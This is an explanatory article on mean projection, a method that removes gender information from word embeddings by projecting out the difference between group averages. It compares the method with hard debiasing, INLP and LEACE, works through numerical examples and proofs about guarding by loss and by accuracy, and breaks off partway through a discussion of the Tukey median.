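# Mean projection: removing a protected attribute from embeddings with one vector

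## Gender in word embeddings and the aim of hiding it from linear classifiers

Mean projection (MP) is a method for removing a protected attribute from embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that represents a word, a text or an image in a model. A protected attribute is a property, such as gender, that a system should not use or reveal. MP takes two labelled groups of embeddings, such as those of male-leaning and female-leaning words, and finds the difference between their average vectors. It then subtracts from every embedding its component along that difference. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) named the method in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* and tested it on gender in English word embeddings, though the operation is a few years older. Their experiments treat gender as male or female only, which they list as a limitation.

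### How gender enters a word's vector

Word embeddings rest on an observation linguists made in the 1950s that words with similar surroundings tend to have similar meanings. Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) textbook *Speech and Language Processing* starts with the simplest way to turn this into numbers, by counting how often each other word appears within four places of a given word. In Wikipedia, *pie* appears near *cherry* 442 times and near *strawberry* 60 times, but near *digital* only 5 times. *Computer* appears near *digital* 1,670 times and near *cherry* twice. Each word's row of counts is its vector, and these counts alone place *cherry* closer to *strawberry* than to *digital*. Word2vec and GloVe, two widely used methods, produce much shorter vectors from the same kind of evidence, often with 300 numbers per word.

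This procedure does not separate a word's meaning from the words writers happen to use near it. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) examined a word2vec embedding trained on Google News articles. Adding and subtracting its vectors completes "man is to king as woman is to" with *queen*, and "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with *homemaker*. They used a program to generate 150 analogies for the pair she/he and showed each one to ten crowdworkers. At least half of the crowdworkers called 29 of the analogies stereotyped, and at least half called 72 of them, such as queen/king, appropriate.

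The associations reflect all the contexts in which a word occurs, not just simple word pairs. Writers use *male nurse* several times more often than *female nurse*, because they tend to leave the expected gender unstated, yet the vector for *nurse* lies closer to the female words. The associations are also not specific to newspaper prose. Bolukbasi and colleagues ordered occupations from most female to most male in a news embedding and in a GloVe embedding of web pages, and the two orders agreed closely (a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement).

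This matters in practice when a system uses embeddings to rank or sort people. Bolukbasi and colleagues imagine a search for a computer science doctoral student at a university whose directory holds 127 nearly identical student pages. Two of the pages differ only in the names John and Mary. Because the embedding places computing terms nearer to male names, a search engine using it would rank John's page higher. *VERB* (Rathore, Dev and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of sorting CVs, and *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) mentions hiring and loan approvals. These are hypothetical examples, not observations of how working systems treated applicants.

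### Linear classifiers, projection and guarding

Most of what follows needs only one operation on vectors, the dot product, which multiplies the matching coordinates of two vectors and adds up the results. When the first vector has length 1, the dot product is how far the second vector extends in the direction of the first, like the shadow a leaning stick casts on a line when the light falls at right angles to that line.

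A linear classifier predicts a class from a weighted sum of an embedding's coordinates, which is the dot product of the embedding and a weight vector. If the sum exceeds a threshold, the classifier predicts "female", and otherwise "male". The points whose sum equals the threshold form a hyperplane, the flat boundary between the two predictions. This boundary is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three, and a 299-dimensional flat surface in 300. The weight vector is perpendicular to it.

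Projection along a vector subtracts from each embedding its component in that vector's direction. For an embedding v and a vector w of length 1, the result is v − (v·w)w. If v = (5, 10) and w = (0.6, 0.8), the dot product is 3 + 8 = 11, and subtracting 11w from v leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose dot product with w is zero. Doing this to every embedding flattens them all onto the nullspace of w, which is the set of all vectors whose dot product with w is zero. A classifier with w as its weight vector then gives every word the same score, so it can't distinguish between them.

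After one projection, a new classifier with different weights may still predict gender from the embeddings. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), by Ravfogel and colleagues, therefore trains a series of classifiers and projects along each one's weight vector before training the next.

Judging whether a classifier has failed requires a baseline. Chance accuracy is the share of correct answers expected from random guessing, which is 50% for a coin toss between two classes. Majority-class accuracy is the share from always naming the largest class. If 90 of 100 biographies describe men, the answer "man" is right 90% of the time, so a classifier with 90% accuracy does no better than always giving that answer. With two groups of equal size, both baselines are 50%, and with three they are one third.

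Ravfogel and colleagues define linear guarding to mean that no linear classifier predicts the attribute from the embeddings more accurately than the majority baseline, which always predicts the most common class. Haghighatkhah and colleagues use a slightly weaker definition, in which no linear classifier exceeds the baseline's accuracy by a significant margin. Neither definition covers classifiers with curved boundaries, which may still be able to predict the attribute.

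Hiding gender from linear classifiers alone is useful in practice because a neural network that classifies texts can be split into an encoder, which produces a vector, and a final linear layer, which turns the vector into a decision. Ravfogel and colleagues argue that if the vectors reaching the final layer are linearly guarded for gender, that layer has no gender information to use.

### Removing one attribute and keeping the rest

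Every method in this field tries to hide gender while keeping the embeddings useful. Replacing every embedding with zeros would hide gender completely, but it would leave nothing to work with. Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted *nurse* to be equally far from *he* and *she*, but they also wanted the words for football to stay together and *father* to stay male. Ravfogel and colleagues wanted the changed vectors to stay as useful as possible for whatever task they serve.

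A projection changes the embeddings only mildly. It removes one dimension of, say, 300 and moves each vector to the nearest point in the remaining space. Removing more directions changes the embeddings more, so it matters whether one direction is enough and how to choose it.

### From word pairs to group averages

Bolukbasi and colleagues derived their gender direction from ten word pairs, including she/he, woman/man and Mary/John. Subtracting one member of a pair from the other gives a different vector for each pair, since *man* is also a verb and an exclamation, and *grandfather*, unlike *grandmother*, can also mean to exempt from a new rule. The researchers therefore applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, to the ten difference vectors. A single direction accounted for most of the variation, and they used it as the gender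 direction.

Their procedure, hard debiasing, removes this direction only from gender-neutral words, so *brother* and *queen* keep their gender. A second step adjusts pairs such as *grandmother*/*grandfather* so that every neutral word is equally far from both members. The procedure requires word lists, and someone has to decide which words count as neutral.

Ten years later, Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured the effect of removing more and more gender directions from GloVe, word2vec and FastText embeddings. The first direction held about 48% of the variation among the pair differences, and the first ten held more than 93%. After they removed the first, neutral words had almost no component left along the gender direction, but the subtraction all but guarantees this. They also used the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), which checks whether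 one set of words, such as occupations, lies closer to male words than another set does. WEAT scores fell slowly and irregularly as they removed more directions, and sometimes rose again. Each further removal also shifted the vectors more, and words lost more of their original nearest neighbours.

Dev and Phillips (2019), in *Attenuating Bias in Word Vectors*, had by then simplified hard debiasing in two ways. They projected every word in the vocabulary, with no list of exceptions, and they found a gender direction without using word pairs. Names are strongly gendered, but John is not the opposite of Amy in the way that *he* is the opposite of *she*, and matching names at random gave an imprecise direction. So they took the difference between the average vector of ten common female names and that of ten common male names, and scaled it to length 1. Its dot product with the direction from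 word pairs was 0.809, so the two were about 36 degrees apart.

Dev and Phillips project all words along the difference between two group averages, exactly as MP does, and they published this operation three years before it was named mean projection. They tested it differently, however. Besides WEAT, they used an Embedding Coherence Test (ECT), which ranks occupations by similarity to the average male word and again by similarity to the average female word, then compares the two rankings. Two further tests checked whether the embedding still matched human judgements of similarity and still solved analogies.

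| Test | Original | Hard debiasing | Projection, word pairs | Projection, name averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WEAT (0 is best) | 1.623 | 1.221 | 1.233 | 1.219 |
| ECT with word pairs (1 is best) | 0.798 | 0.917 | 0.996 | 0.943 |
| ECT with names (1 is best) | 0.832 | 0.968 | 0.935 | 0.999 |
| Word similarity (higher is better) | 0.637 | 0.537 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Analogies (higher is better) | 0.623 | 0.561 | 0.565 | 0.584 |

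The 0.999 is less impressive than it looks because projection removes the difference between two averages, so they coincide and any ranking based on them has to agree. Rathore and colleagues point this out for their own use of the test. Projection using the direction from the name averages scored 0.943 on the word pairs, which weren't used to set that direction, against 0.917 for hard debiasing. On the names, however, hard debiasing beat projection using the word-pair direction. The evidence that simple projection removes more bias is therefore mixed, but there is a better case that it does less damage. This is clearest on word similarity, where the score fell by a tenth of a point with hard debiasing and by about a hundredth with projection.

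Averages also work when there are no natural pairs. Dev and Phillips built a direction from half of a list of African-American and European-American names and used the other half for testing. The WEAT score for pleasant and unpleasant associations fell from 1.803 to 0.425. For names typical of older and younger people, it fell only from 0.915 to 0.704.

By 2021, Rathore and colleagues were calling the direction "2-means". They credit it to Dev and Phillips and note that the two groups can differ in size. They also used it outside language, on embeddings of restaurants computed from card payments. These embeddings mostly reflected location, but after they projected out the difference between San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles restaurants, restaurants with similar food clustered together.

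Haghighatkhah and colleagues do not cite the 2019 paper. They do mention a similar method that Zhang and colleagues developed independently in 2022 to study how the brain responds to syntax and meaning. That method also uses class averages but needs one more projection. Haghighatkhah and colleagues averaged 7,500 male-leaning and 7,500 female-leaning words, compared with ten names for each gender in the 2019 paper. Like Ravfogel and colleagues, they chose these words by closeness to the difference between *he* and *she*, so the method still depends partly on a word pair. To test for linear guarding, they trained new classifiers on the projected embeddings and checked whether accuracy had dropped to the baseline. This is a stricter test than WEAT or ECT, because an embedding can score well on both while a classifier still sorts its words by gender.

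Projection along a single mean difference remains in use. Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, applied it to language models such as BERT, which compute a new vector for a word in each sentence. They wanted to remove grammatical gender from nearly 6,000 nouns for inanimate things in each of Spanish and French, where the moon is feminine and the sun masculine, while keeping the difference between *actor* and *actriz*. On a combined score for both aims, the difference between the masculine and feminine averages reached 0.870, compared with 0.771 for the weight vector of a linear classifier and 0.578 for linear discriminant analysis, an older statistical method for separating groups. Half of that score depends on how far the gap between masculine and feminine nouns closes, which favours a method that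 works by closing the gap between averages. The score does not involve training a new classifier on the projected nouns, so the comparison does not show whether a linear classifier could still detect their gender.

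## Building the projection from two or three groups of words

Haghighatkhah and colleagues base mean projection on the idea that two groups with similar distributions are hard to separate with a linear classifier. The mean is one of the most characteristic values of a distribution, so they choose the projection that makes the two group means identical.

### From two means to one direction

The procedure has four steps:

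1. Collect the embeddings of two groups, such as female-leaning and male-leaning words.
2. Average each group, coordinate by coordinate. If every embedding has 300 numbers, so does each mean.
3. Subtract one mean from the other to get the mean difference δ, and divide δ by its own length to get a vector w of length 1.
4. Replace every embedding x with x − (x·w)w.

Suppose the female-leaning words have the mean (3, 1) and the male-leaning words (−1, 3). The mean difference is δ = (4, −2), and dividing it by its length, about 4.47, gives w as roughly (0.89, −0.45). The dot product of (3, 1) and w is about 2.24. Subtracting 2.24w, which is (2, −1), leaves (1, 2). For the male mean the dot product is about −2.24, and subtracting (−2, 1) from (−1, 3) also leaves (1, 2). A word at (0, 5), which may belong to neither group, moves to (2, 4). Both (1, 2) and (2, 4) lie on the line through the origin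 at right angles to w, so the embeddings still have two coordinates but now vary in only one dimension.

After projection, the two groups have the same mean, whatever the data. Projection is linear, so the mean of a projected group is the projection of its mean, and the difference between the two projected means is the projection of δ. That projection is zero because δ lies along w, the direction being removed. Individual words from the two groups can still be far apart.

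Step 3 must divide δ by its length. With δ in place of w, the formula would subtract ten times δ from (3, 1) and give (−37, 21). The order of subtraction doesn't matter, because reversing w changes two signs that cancel out. The relative size of the groups has no direct effect, since each group contributes one mean.

In the example, the shared mean (1, 2) lies halfway between the original means only because both were equally far from the origin. With means of (3, 1) and (−1, 1), the projection would move both to (0, 1), but the halfway point is (1, 1). Adding the same multiple of w to every projected word would move the shared mean to the halfway point. This wouldn't help a linear classifier, because every word would shift by the same amount.

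Only the first three steps use the labels. Once w has been computed, step 4 works on any embedding from the same model, including those of unlabelled words and texts written later. For example, a system that sorts CVs could apply it to applicants without a record of their gender.

### The word groups of the 2022 study

In their 2022 study, Haghighatkhah and colleagues reused the word groups that Ravfogel and colleagues had built for INLP. The words come from a GloVe embedding with 300 numbers per word, limited to the 150,000 most common words. The male-leaning group contains the 7,500 words nearest to *he* − *she*, and the female-leaning group contains the 7,500 nearest to *she* − *he*. The neutral group contains 7,500 words drawn at random from those with only a small component along this line. Ravfogel and colleagues split the 22,500 words into 11,025 for training, 4,725 for development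 and the remaining 30% for testing. Haghighatkhah and colleagues used the same split to test their classifiers.

The two papers give different limits for a neutral word, 0.03 in 2020 and 0.3 in 2022, although Haghighatkhah and colleagues describe the random selection as the same. One of the figures is probably a misprint. The difference matters to anyone repeating the experiment, because a limit of 0.3 would let in words with a clear leaning. Two random directions in 300 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (their dot product when both are scaled to length 1) only about 0.06 above or below zero.

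A word counts as female-leaning if its vector points towards *she* and away from *he*, whether it refers to women by definition, like *mother*, or just tends to occur in similar texts. No person labelled the words as male or female. The INLP code released with *nullspace projection* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) is set to keep first names and inherently gendered words in the vocabulary. The researchers also urge users not to treat the results as gender-neutral embeddings, since "one relatively simple definition of gender association" guided the work. MP uses the same words and the same definition.

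The selection makes the groups easy to tell apart. In both studies, a linear classifier separated the male-leaning from the female-leaning words perfectly before any projection. This is weak evidence about gender in English, because the researchers picked the groups from opposite ends of the *he* − *she* direction, so a classifier with that vector as its weights can separate them. The remaining 127,500 words, many of which presumably have a weaker leaning, belong to no group and affect neither the means nor the test.

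The mean difference usually points in a different direction from *he* − *she*, even though that vector determined which group each word joined. Suppose embeddings have two coordinates, where the first is the *he* − *she* component and the second tends to be half the first. If the male-leaning words average 2 on the first coordinate and the female-leaning words average −2, their averages on the second will be about 1 and −1. The mean difference is then about (4, 2). Deleting only the first coordinate would leave the group means about 2 apart on the second, while removing the component along the mean difference makes them equal on both.

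*Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP)*, a blog post by Ravfogel and Elazar about their method, reports a similar result in the real embeddings. After they removed the directions *he* − *she*, *John* − *Mary* and *father* − *mother*, a linear classifier still recovered the gender labels with 98.7% accuracy, even though the vector used to define the labels was gone. Averaging thousands of words also captures other average differences between the two groups. This is the main advantage of a group mean over a word pair, but it also means that a topic more common in one group, such as sport, becomes part of the direction.

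### Three groups need two directions

Including the neutral words gives three means, F for the feminine words, M for the masculine and N for the neutral. Haghighatkhah and colleagues use two vectors for projection, N − F and N − M. They don't need a third vector for F − M because it equals (N − M) − (N − F), so a projection that reduces both of those differences to zero also reduces F − M to zero.

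In the same way, k groups need up to k − 1 directions, because the differences between one mean and the other k − 1 means determine all the remaining differences. They need fewer if the means line up. For instance, if N lay exactly midway between F and M, N − F and N − M would point along the same line, and one direction would be enough.

To make all the group means equal, a linear edit must send every difference between them to zero, so it must remove at least the dimensions those differences span. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) uses the term "linear guarding rank" for the smallest number of dimensions an edit must remove to meet a stated standard of guarding. If the standard is equal group means, the rank is the number of independent differences between the means, which is at most k − 1 for k groups. The "single projection" in the title of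 the 2022 paper therefore removes one dimension for two groups and two dimensions for three.

Removing two directions takes more care than removing one, because N − F and N − M are rarely perpendicular. Take the means F = (−1, 0, 1), M = (1, 0, 1) and N = (0, 1, 0). Then N − F = (1, 1, −1) and N − M = (−1, 1, −1), which are about 71 degrees apart. Projecting everything along N − F brings F and N together, but then projecting the results along the original N − M doesn't bring M to the same point. F and N end up at about (−0.11, 0.44, 0.56), and M at about (0.33, 0.67, 0.33). The distance between N and M is still about 31% of what it was, so the masculine words still have a different mean from the other two groups.

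The cause is that N − M has a component along N − F. Each time the second projection subtracts a multiple of N − M from a word, it puts back a little of the direction that the first projection had removed. The remedy is to make the vectors perpendicular beforehand:

- Scale N − F to length 1 and call the result u₁.
- Subtract from N − M its own component along u₁, which leaves (−4/3, 2/3, −2/3), and scale this to length 1 to get u₂.
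- Replace every embedding x with x − (x·u₁)u₁ − (x·u₂)u₂.

All three means are now (0, 0.5, 0.5), so both differences are zero. The vectors u₁ and u₂ form an orthonormal basis, meaning that each has length 1 and they are perpendicular. Recalculating the means after the first projection and using the new difference between N and M for the second gives the same result.

*Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) gives a compact formula for removing any number of directions, x(I − UᵀU). Here x is a row of numbers, I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the rows of U are the directions to remove. The formula is correct only if those rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. If N − F and N − M in the example were only scaled to length 1, the formula would leave a third of the length of each difference.

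INLP avoids the problem because it trains each classifier on embeddings it has already projected, which makes each new weight vector perpendicular to the earlier ones. Ravfogel and colleagues also guard against rounding errors that build up over many multiplications. They add the projections onto the removed directions and compute the nullspace of the sum, which works for directions at any angle.

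Haghighatkhah and colleagues say that they use both vectors but don't describe how they combine them. Accuracy on their three groups fell to about a third, the level of random guessing, so a large leftover difference is unlikely. Their code is public as a Jupyter notebook, debias-mean-projection, listed with the software of TU Eindhoven's algorithms group. Anyone who reuses it for three or more groups can check this step by applying the finished projection to N − F and N − M. Both results should be zero, apart from rounding.

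### Removing the class means themselves

The similar method from brain research removes slightly more from the embeddings. In *Probing Word Syntactic Representations in the Brain by a Feature Elimination Method*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) studied which brain regions respond to particular grammatical features. Nineteen people listened to stories in a brain scanner, and the researchers used the embeddings of the words to predict the activity at each point in the brain. They then removed one feature, such as part of speech, from the embeddings and looked for places where the predictions became significantly worse.

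To remove a feature with k classes, they average each class and project onto the nullspace of the k means, which sends every mean to the origin. MP makes the means equal to one another, but not necessarily zero. Sending them all to zero can remove one more dimension, k instead of k − 1. In the two-dimensional example above, the means (3, 1) and (−1, 3) span the whole plane, so this method would reduce every word to zero. Losing an extra dimension matters much less in BERT, whose embeddings have 768. The two methods remove the same space if one first subtracts the overall mean from every embedding, because the class means, weighted by class size, then add up to zero.

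Zhang and colleagues arrived at the means by approximation. They looked for the weight vectors that would best separate the classes, found the exact problem very hard to solve, and simplified it by assuming that the length and direction of certain vectors were independent. Their tests suggest that the shortcut works fairly well. They removed part of speech, which had 22 classes, from BERT embeddings and trained new linear classifiers for this feature and three others:

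| Feature to predict | Majority class | Original BERT | After INLP | After removing class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (removed) | 11.8% | 97.9% | 16.6% | 21.8% |
| Named entities | 19.5% | 78.9% | 48.0% | 77.5% |
| Semantic roles | 42.4% | 78.0% | 66.9% | 72.8% |
| Dependency relations | 12.3% | 93.2% | 84.7% | 86.5% |

INLP hid part of speech somewhat better, but it also removed much of the information about named entities, such as organisations and places. Neither method brought accuracy down to the majority baseline, so neither achieved linear guarding as Ravfogel and colleagues define it. The embeddings kept most of their agreement with human judgements of word similarity, with the correlation falling from 0.699 to between 0.678 and 0.688 after the researchers removed any one of the four features.

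A third recipe compares each class with all the others. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, subtract from each class mean the mean of the remaining classes. They credit this form to Zhang and colleagues, whose published formula uses the class means alone. It produces k vectors, and Dobrzeniecka and colleagues accordingly count one removed direction per class. The vectors can't all be independent, though. Let m be the mean of all the data and pᵢ the share of the data in class i, whose mean is μᵢ. The mean of the remaining classes is (m − pᵢμᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ), and subtracting it from μᵢ gives

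wᵢ = (μᵢ − m)/(1 − pᵢ).

Each vector therefore points from the overall mean toward a class mean. Weighted by pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), the vectors wᵢ sum to m − m = 0, so any one of them is a combination of the others, and the k vectors span at most k − 1 dimensions. MP removes these same dimensions with its k − 1 differences. For the three means F, M and N with equally large groups, the vectors are (−1.5, −0.5, 0.5), (1.5, −0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1, −1), which sum to zero.

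In practice a computer may still remove k dimensions. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 41 classes of grammatical relation from one set of BERT embeddings, the number of independent dimensions in their test data fell from 760 to 727. That is 41 fewer than the embeddings' full 768, so the projection apparently removed 41 dimensions where 40 would have been enough. Their figures for 45 and 12 classes fit the same pattern. Rounding error is a plausible cause, because it can make dependent vectors look independent and so add a direction unrelated to the classes to the basis. Losing one extra dimension in 768 does little harm, and leaving out one class or discarding near-zero directions prevents it.

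### Cost

MP takes little computation because it involves no training. For two groups of 7,500 words with 300 numbers each, computing the means takes about 4.5 million additions. Applying the projection takes around 600 multiplications per word, half for the dot product and half for the subtraction. More groups add little computation. With k groups, a program still reads each labelled embedding once, then makes only k − 1 vectors perpendicular to each other. MP also gives the same direction every time it is run on the same data. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues needed more iterations of INLP than an earlier study of the same task, which they attribute to random factors in INLP's training. They recommend trying MP first, because it takes less computation than LEACE, and adding LEACE if checks on the results raise concerns.

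### What the labels leave out

MP can only find the attribute that its labels describe. Haghighatkhah and colleagues warn that unrepresentative words would harm any of these projection methods, but random labelling errors matter much less than systematic ones. If a random tenth of the words in each group had their labels swapped, each mean would move about a tenth of the way towards the other. δ would shrink to about 80% of its length, but its direction would barely change, so dividing by the length would give almost the same w. If instead the female-leaning group consisted mostly of first names and the male-leaning group mostly of job titles, w would partly be a direction from jobs to names, and adding more words of the same kind would not correct it.

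The labels in the 2022 study also treat gender as a line with *he* at one end and *she* at the other. Its neutral group is a sample of words near the middle of that line and does not stand for non-binary people. Adding a group for them would be mathematically easy, since it requires at most one more direction, but finding enough words is harder. Haghighatkhah and colleagues point out that references such as singular *they* are underrepresented in text, and they expect sparse data to be a problem if language models turn out to hold stereotypes about non-binary gender. In 2022, they knew of no study on whether models hold such stereotypes.

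All their experiments were in English, and they doubt that the method would work as well in languages with grammatical gender. In such languages, words for women are nearly always grammatically feminine and words for men masculine, so the difference between the two means contains both social and grammatical gender. Projecting it out is likely to remove a grammatical property that other tasks may need. Xiao and Li wanted to remove only the grammatical part, and could do so by averaging nouns for inanimate things, which have no social gender. Removing only the social part would require groups of words that differ in the gender of the people they describe but share the same grammatical gender, and these are much harder to collect.

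## When equal group means hide the attribute and when they do not

Haghighatkhah and colleagues (2022) chose equal group means as a practical way to make two groups hard to tell apart, and relied on experiments to show that classifiers then failed. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that equal means are exactly the right target if we judge a classifier by its loss. But equal means can leave the attribute almost fully exposed if we measure accuracy instead.

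### Loss, convexity and the best constant guess

A linear classifier can add a constant b to its weighted sum to get a score, w·x + b, and predict "female" when the score is positive and "male" when it is negative. Accuracy depends only on the score's sign. Training normally uses a loss instead, which measures how badly a score fits the correct label.

The most common choice is cross-entropy loss. It converts a score s into a probability of "female" using 1/(1 + e^−s). The loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. A score of 0 gives a probability of one half and a loss of 0.693 for either label. For a word labelled female, a score of 3 gives a loss of 0.049, and a score of −3 gives a loss of 3.049.

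Cross-entropy loss is convex, which means a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines (SVMs), the linear classifiers in most of the INLP and MP experiments, are also convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average convex loss of several scores is at least as high as the loss of their average. The scores 3 and −3 from the example have an average loss of 1.549, while their average, 0, has a loss of 0.693.

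A constant predictor ignores the embedding and gives every word the same score. With two groups of equal size, its lowest possible cross-entropy loss is 0.693. Belrose and colleagues' version of linear guarding, linear guarding by loss, requires that no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant predictor, for any convex loss.

### Proof that equal means are sufficient and necessary

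Suppose that the female-leaning and male-leaning words have the same mean m, and take any linear predictor and any convex loss.

1. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within each group is at least the loss of that group's average score.
2. Because the score is linear, a group's average score is the score of its mean. For both groups this is w·m + b.
3. The overall loss is therefore at least as high as if every word had the score w·m + b. A predictor that gives every word this score is a constant predictor, so its loss can't be lower than that of the best constant.

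Moving every word to the mean of its group could only make the classifier's task easier. If the group means are equal, this would put all the words at the same point, where no classifier can tell them apart.

The converse is also true. If no linear predictor beats the best constant, the group means must be equal. Cross-entropy loss alone is enough to show this. Let p be the share of words labelled female, and let μ_F and μ_M be the group means. The best constant predictor has zero weights and gives every word the probability p. The gradient, which shows how the average loss responds to a small change in each weight, is then

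p(p − 1)μ_F + (1 − p)pμ_M = −p(1 − p)(μ_F − μ_M) = −p(1 − p)δ.

The factors p − 1 and p are the slopes of the loss for a female and a male word. If δ is not zero, moving the weights slightly in the direction of δ lowers the loss below that of the best constant, so the constant can be optimal only if δ is zero. Belrose and colleagues prove that with any number of classes, the constant can likewise be optimal only if all the classes have the same mean.

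According to a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group where Belrose worked on LEACE, any linear predictor that beats the best constant must have a weight vector whose dot product with δ is positive. This holds for any convex loss that never rises as the score moves towards the correct label. Conversely, any weight vector with a positive dot product can beat the constant after suitable rescaling and a shift. Before projection, half of all weight directions therefore contain some usable information about gender, although most contain very little. After MP, the mean difference is zero, so no weight vector has a positive dot product with it.

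### What an edit must remove

Belrose and colleagues also show that the group means are equal exactly when the embeddings have zero covariance with the label. With two groups, we can label female-leaning words 1 and male-leaning words 0. The covariance of a coordinate with the label is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. This equals p(1 − p) times the matching coordinate of δ, where p is the fraction of words labeled 1 and δ is the difference between the group means. The covariance is therefore zero for every coordinate exactly when δ is zero.

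An affine edit multiplies each embedding by a matrix P and adds a fixed vector. The fixed vector shifts both means equally, so the new mean difference is Pδ. The edit achieves linear guarding by loss exactly when Pδ = 0, so removing one direction is enough for two classes. MP is one of many edits that meet this condition, and LEACE is the one that changes the embeddings least on average.

An orthogonal projection along a single vector removes the whole mean difference only if that vector points along δ. If the vector makes an angle θ with δ, the projection leaves a mean difference of sin θ times the original length. In Dev and Phillips's data, the gender direction from word pairs had a dot product of 0.809 with the direction from name averages. Projecting along the word-pair direction would leave about 59% of the difference between the average female and male names, and a linear predictor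 could still beat a constant on those names.

Equal means also matter for fairness. Statistical parity, as Belrose and colleagues use the term, requires a system's average output to be the same for every group. All linear scores meet this requirement exactly when the group means are equal. Step 2 above proves one direction, and the other follows because each coordinate of an embedding is itself a linear score. If an employer ranked CVs by a weighted sum of their projected embeddings, the men and women in the data used for the projection would have the same average score. However, the employer would probably invite only candidates above some cut-off, and two groups with the same average can have very different shares above it.

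### High accuracy despite equal means

Loss and accuracy can lead to very different conclusions about whether an attribute is hidden. Suppose ten male-leaning words lie at (0, 0), nine female-leaning words at (1, 4), and one female-leaning word at (−9, 4). The male mean is (0, 0) and the female mean is (0, 4), so δ is (0, 4) and MP sets the second coordinate of every word to zero. In the first coordinate, the ten male-leaning words are at 0, nine female-leaning words are at 1, and one is at −9. Both means are 0, but a classifier that predicts "female" above 0.5 gets 19 of the 20 words right, an accuracy of 95%, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

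This doesn't contradict the theorem. Accuracy counts every error equally, however extreme the score, so it isn't a convex loss and Jensen's inequality does not apply. With the score x − 0.5, each of the 19 correct words has a cross-entropy loss of 0.474, but the word at −9 has a loss of 9.5. The average loss is 0.925, worse than a constant predictor's 0.693.

The gap between loss and accuracy also affects what a failed classifier shows. A logistic regression (a linear classifier that minimises cross-entropy loss) trained on these 20 words would have a weight of zero and give every word a probability of one half. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that this always happens once the group means are equal, if the loss is strictly convex and training on the same data reaches the optimum. The paper adds that other linear scores may still rank the groups. In the example,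 a randomly chosen female-leaning word has a higher coordinate than a randomly chosen male-leaning word 90% of the time. Chance accuracy from a newly trained classifier is therefore good evidence that ordinary training finds no useful rule, but it does not prove that no accurate linear rule exists.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) shows that the two measures can also disagree when guarding by loss is only approximate. The paper considers a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. If that probability is 0.51, the classifier's loss is 0.673, barely below the 0.693 from always predicting one half, but its accuracy is 100%. The paper therefore defines guarding by accuracy separately. It shows that, for two groups of equal size, guarding by accuracy limits how much a linear classifier's yes-or-no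 decisions can differ between the groups.

A classifier labels some share of each group "female", and its accuracy is 50% plus half the difference between those two shares. So if no linear classifier is more than 52% accurate, no linear yes-or-no decision can favour either group by more than four percentage points. In the 20-word example, nine of the ten female-leaning words and none of the male-leaning words lie above the cut-off, so the difference is 90 points and the accuracy is 95%.

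Guarding by accuracy is a more useful standard for decisions, but perfect guarding is impossible on real data. If two groups each have 7,500 words, all with different embeddings, a linear boundary can separate the outermost word in some direction from the rest. A classifier that gives this word its correct label and every other word the opposite label gets 7,501 of the 15,000 words right, one more than a constant guess. Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore reasonably require only that no linear classifier beats the baseline by a significant margin.

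Equal group means guarantee only that a linear classifier will make at least one error. If it separated the groups perfectly, their means would lie on opposite sides of its boundary. But if 7,499 female-leaning words were at 1, one was at −7,499 and all the male-leaning words were at 0, both means would be 0 and a linear classifier could still get all but one of the 15,000 words right.

In *Obstructing Classification via Projection*, Haghighatkhah, Meulemans and colleagues (2021) had earlier studied this weaker aim of ending perfect separation. They considered points with several binary attributes, where a hyperplane could perfectly separate the two values of each attribute. If every combination of attribute values occurs and the points are in general position (free of special alignments), one projection can end perfect separation for one attribute while preserving it for all the others.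 If even one combination is missing, this may be impossible. Even when the projection succeeds, a classifier may still predict the targeted attribute almost perfectly.

### Tukey depth and the Tukey median

The word at (−9, 4) causes the problem in the 20-word example because it pulls the female mean away from the other nine words. *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* (Kamath, 2024) notes that changing one data point can move a mean by any distance. A median is much more stable. The numbers 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100 have a mean of 22 and a median of 3, and replacing 100 with a million would leave the median at 3.

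Haghighatkhah and colleagues therefore considered a version of the median for many dimensions, based on Tukey depth. A half-space is everything on one side of a hyperplane, including the hyperplane itself. The Tukey depth of a location is the smallest number of data points in any half-space whose boundary passes through it. For the five numbers above, the location 3 has depth 3, because each side has three numbers when 3 itself is counted on both. The mean, 22, has depth 1, because only one number lies above it.

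A Tukey median is a location with the greatest possible depth, and it need not be a data point. If n points are spread evenly around a centre, the median's depth is close to n/2. For other arrangements it can be much lower, but in d dimensions it is always at least n/(d + 1).

To prove this, consider all half-spaces that contain more than a share d/(d + 1) of the points. Each leaves out fewer than n/(d + 1) points, so any d + 1 of them together leave out fewer than n and have a data point in common. Helly's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, then implies that some location q lies in all of them. Suppose that a half-space with q on its boundary contained fewer than n/(d + 1) points. Then more than a share d/(d + 1) would lie strictly on the other side, and some half-space would contain all of those points but not q, which contradicts the choice of q.

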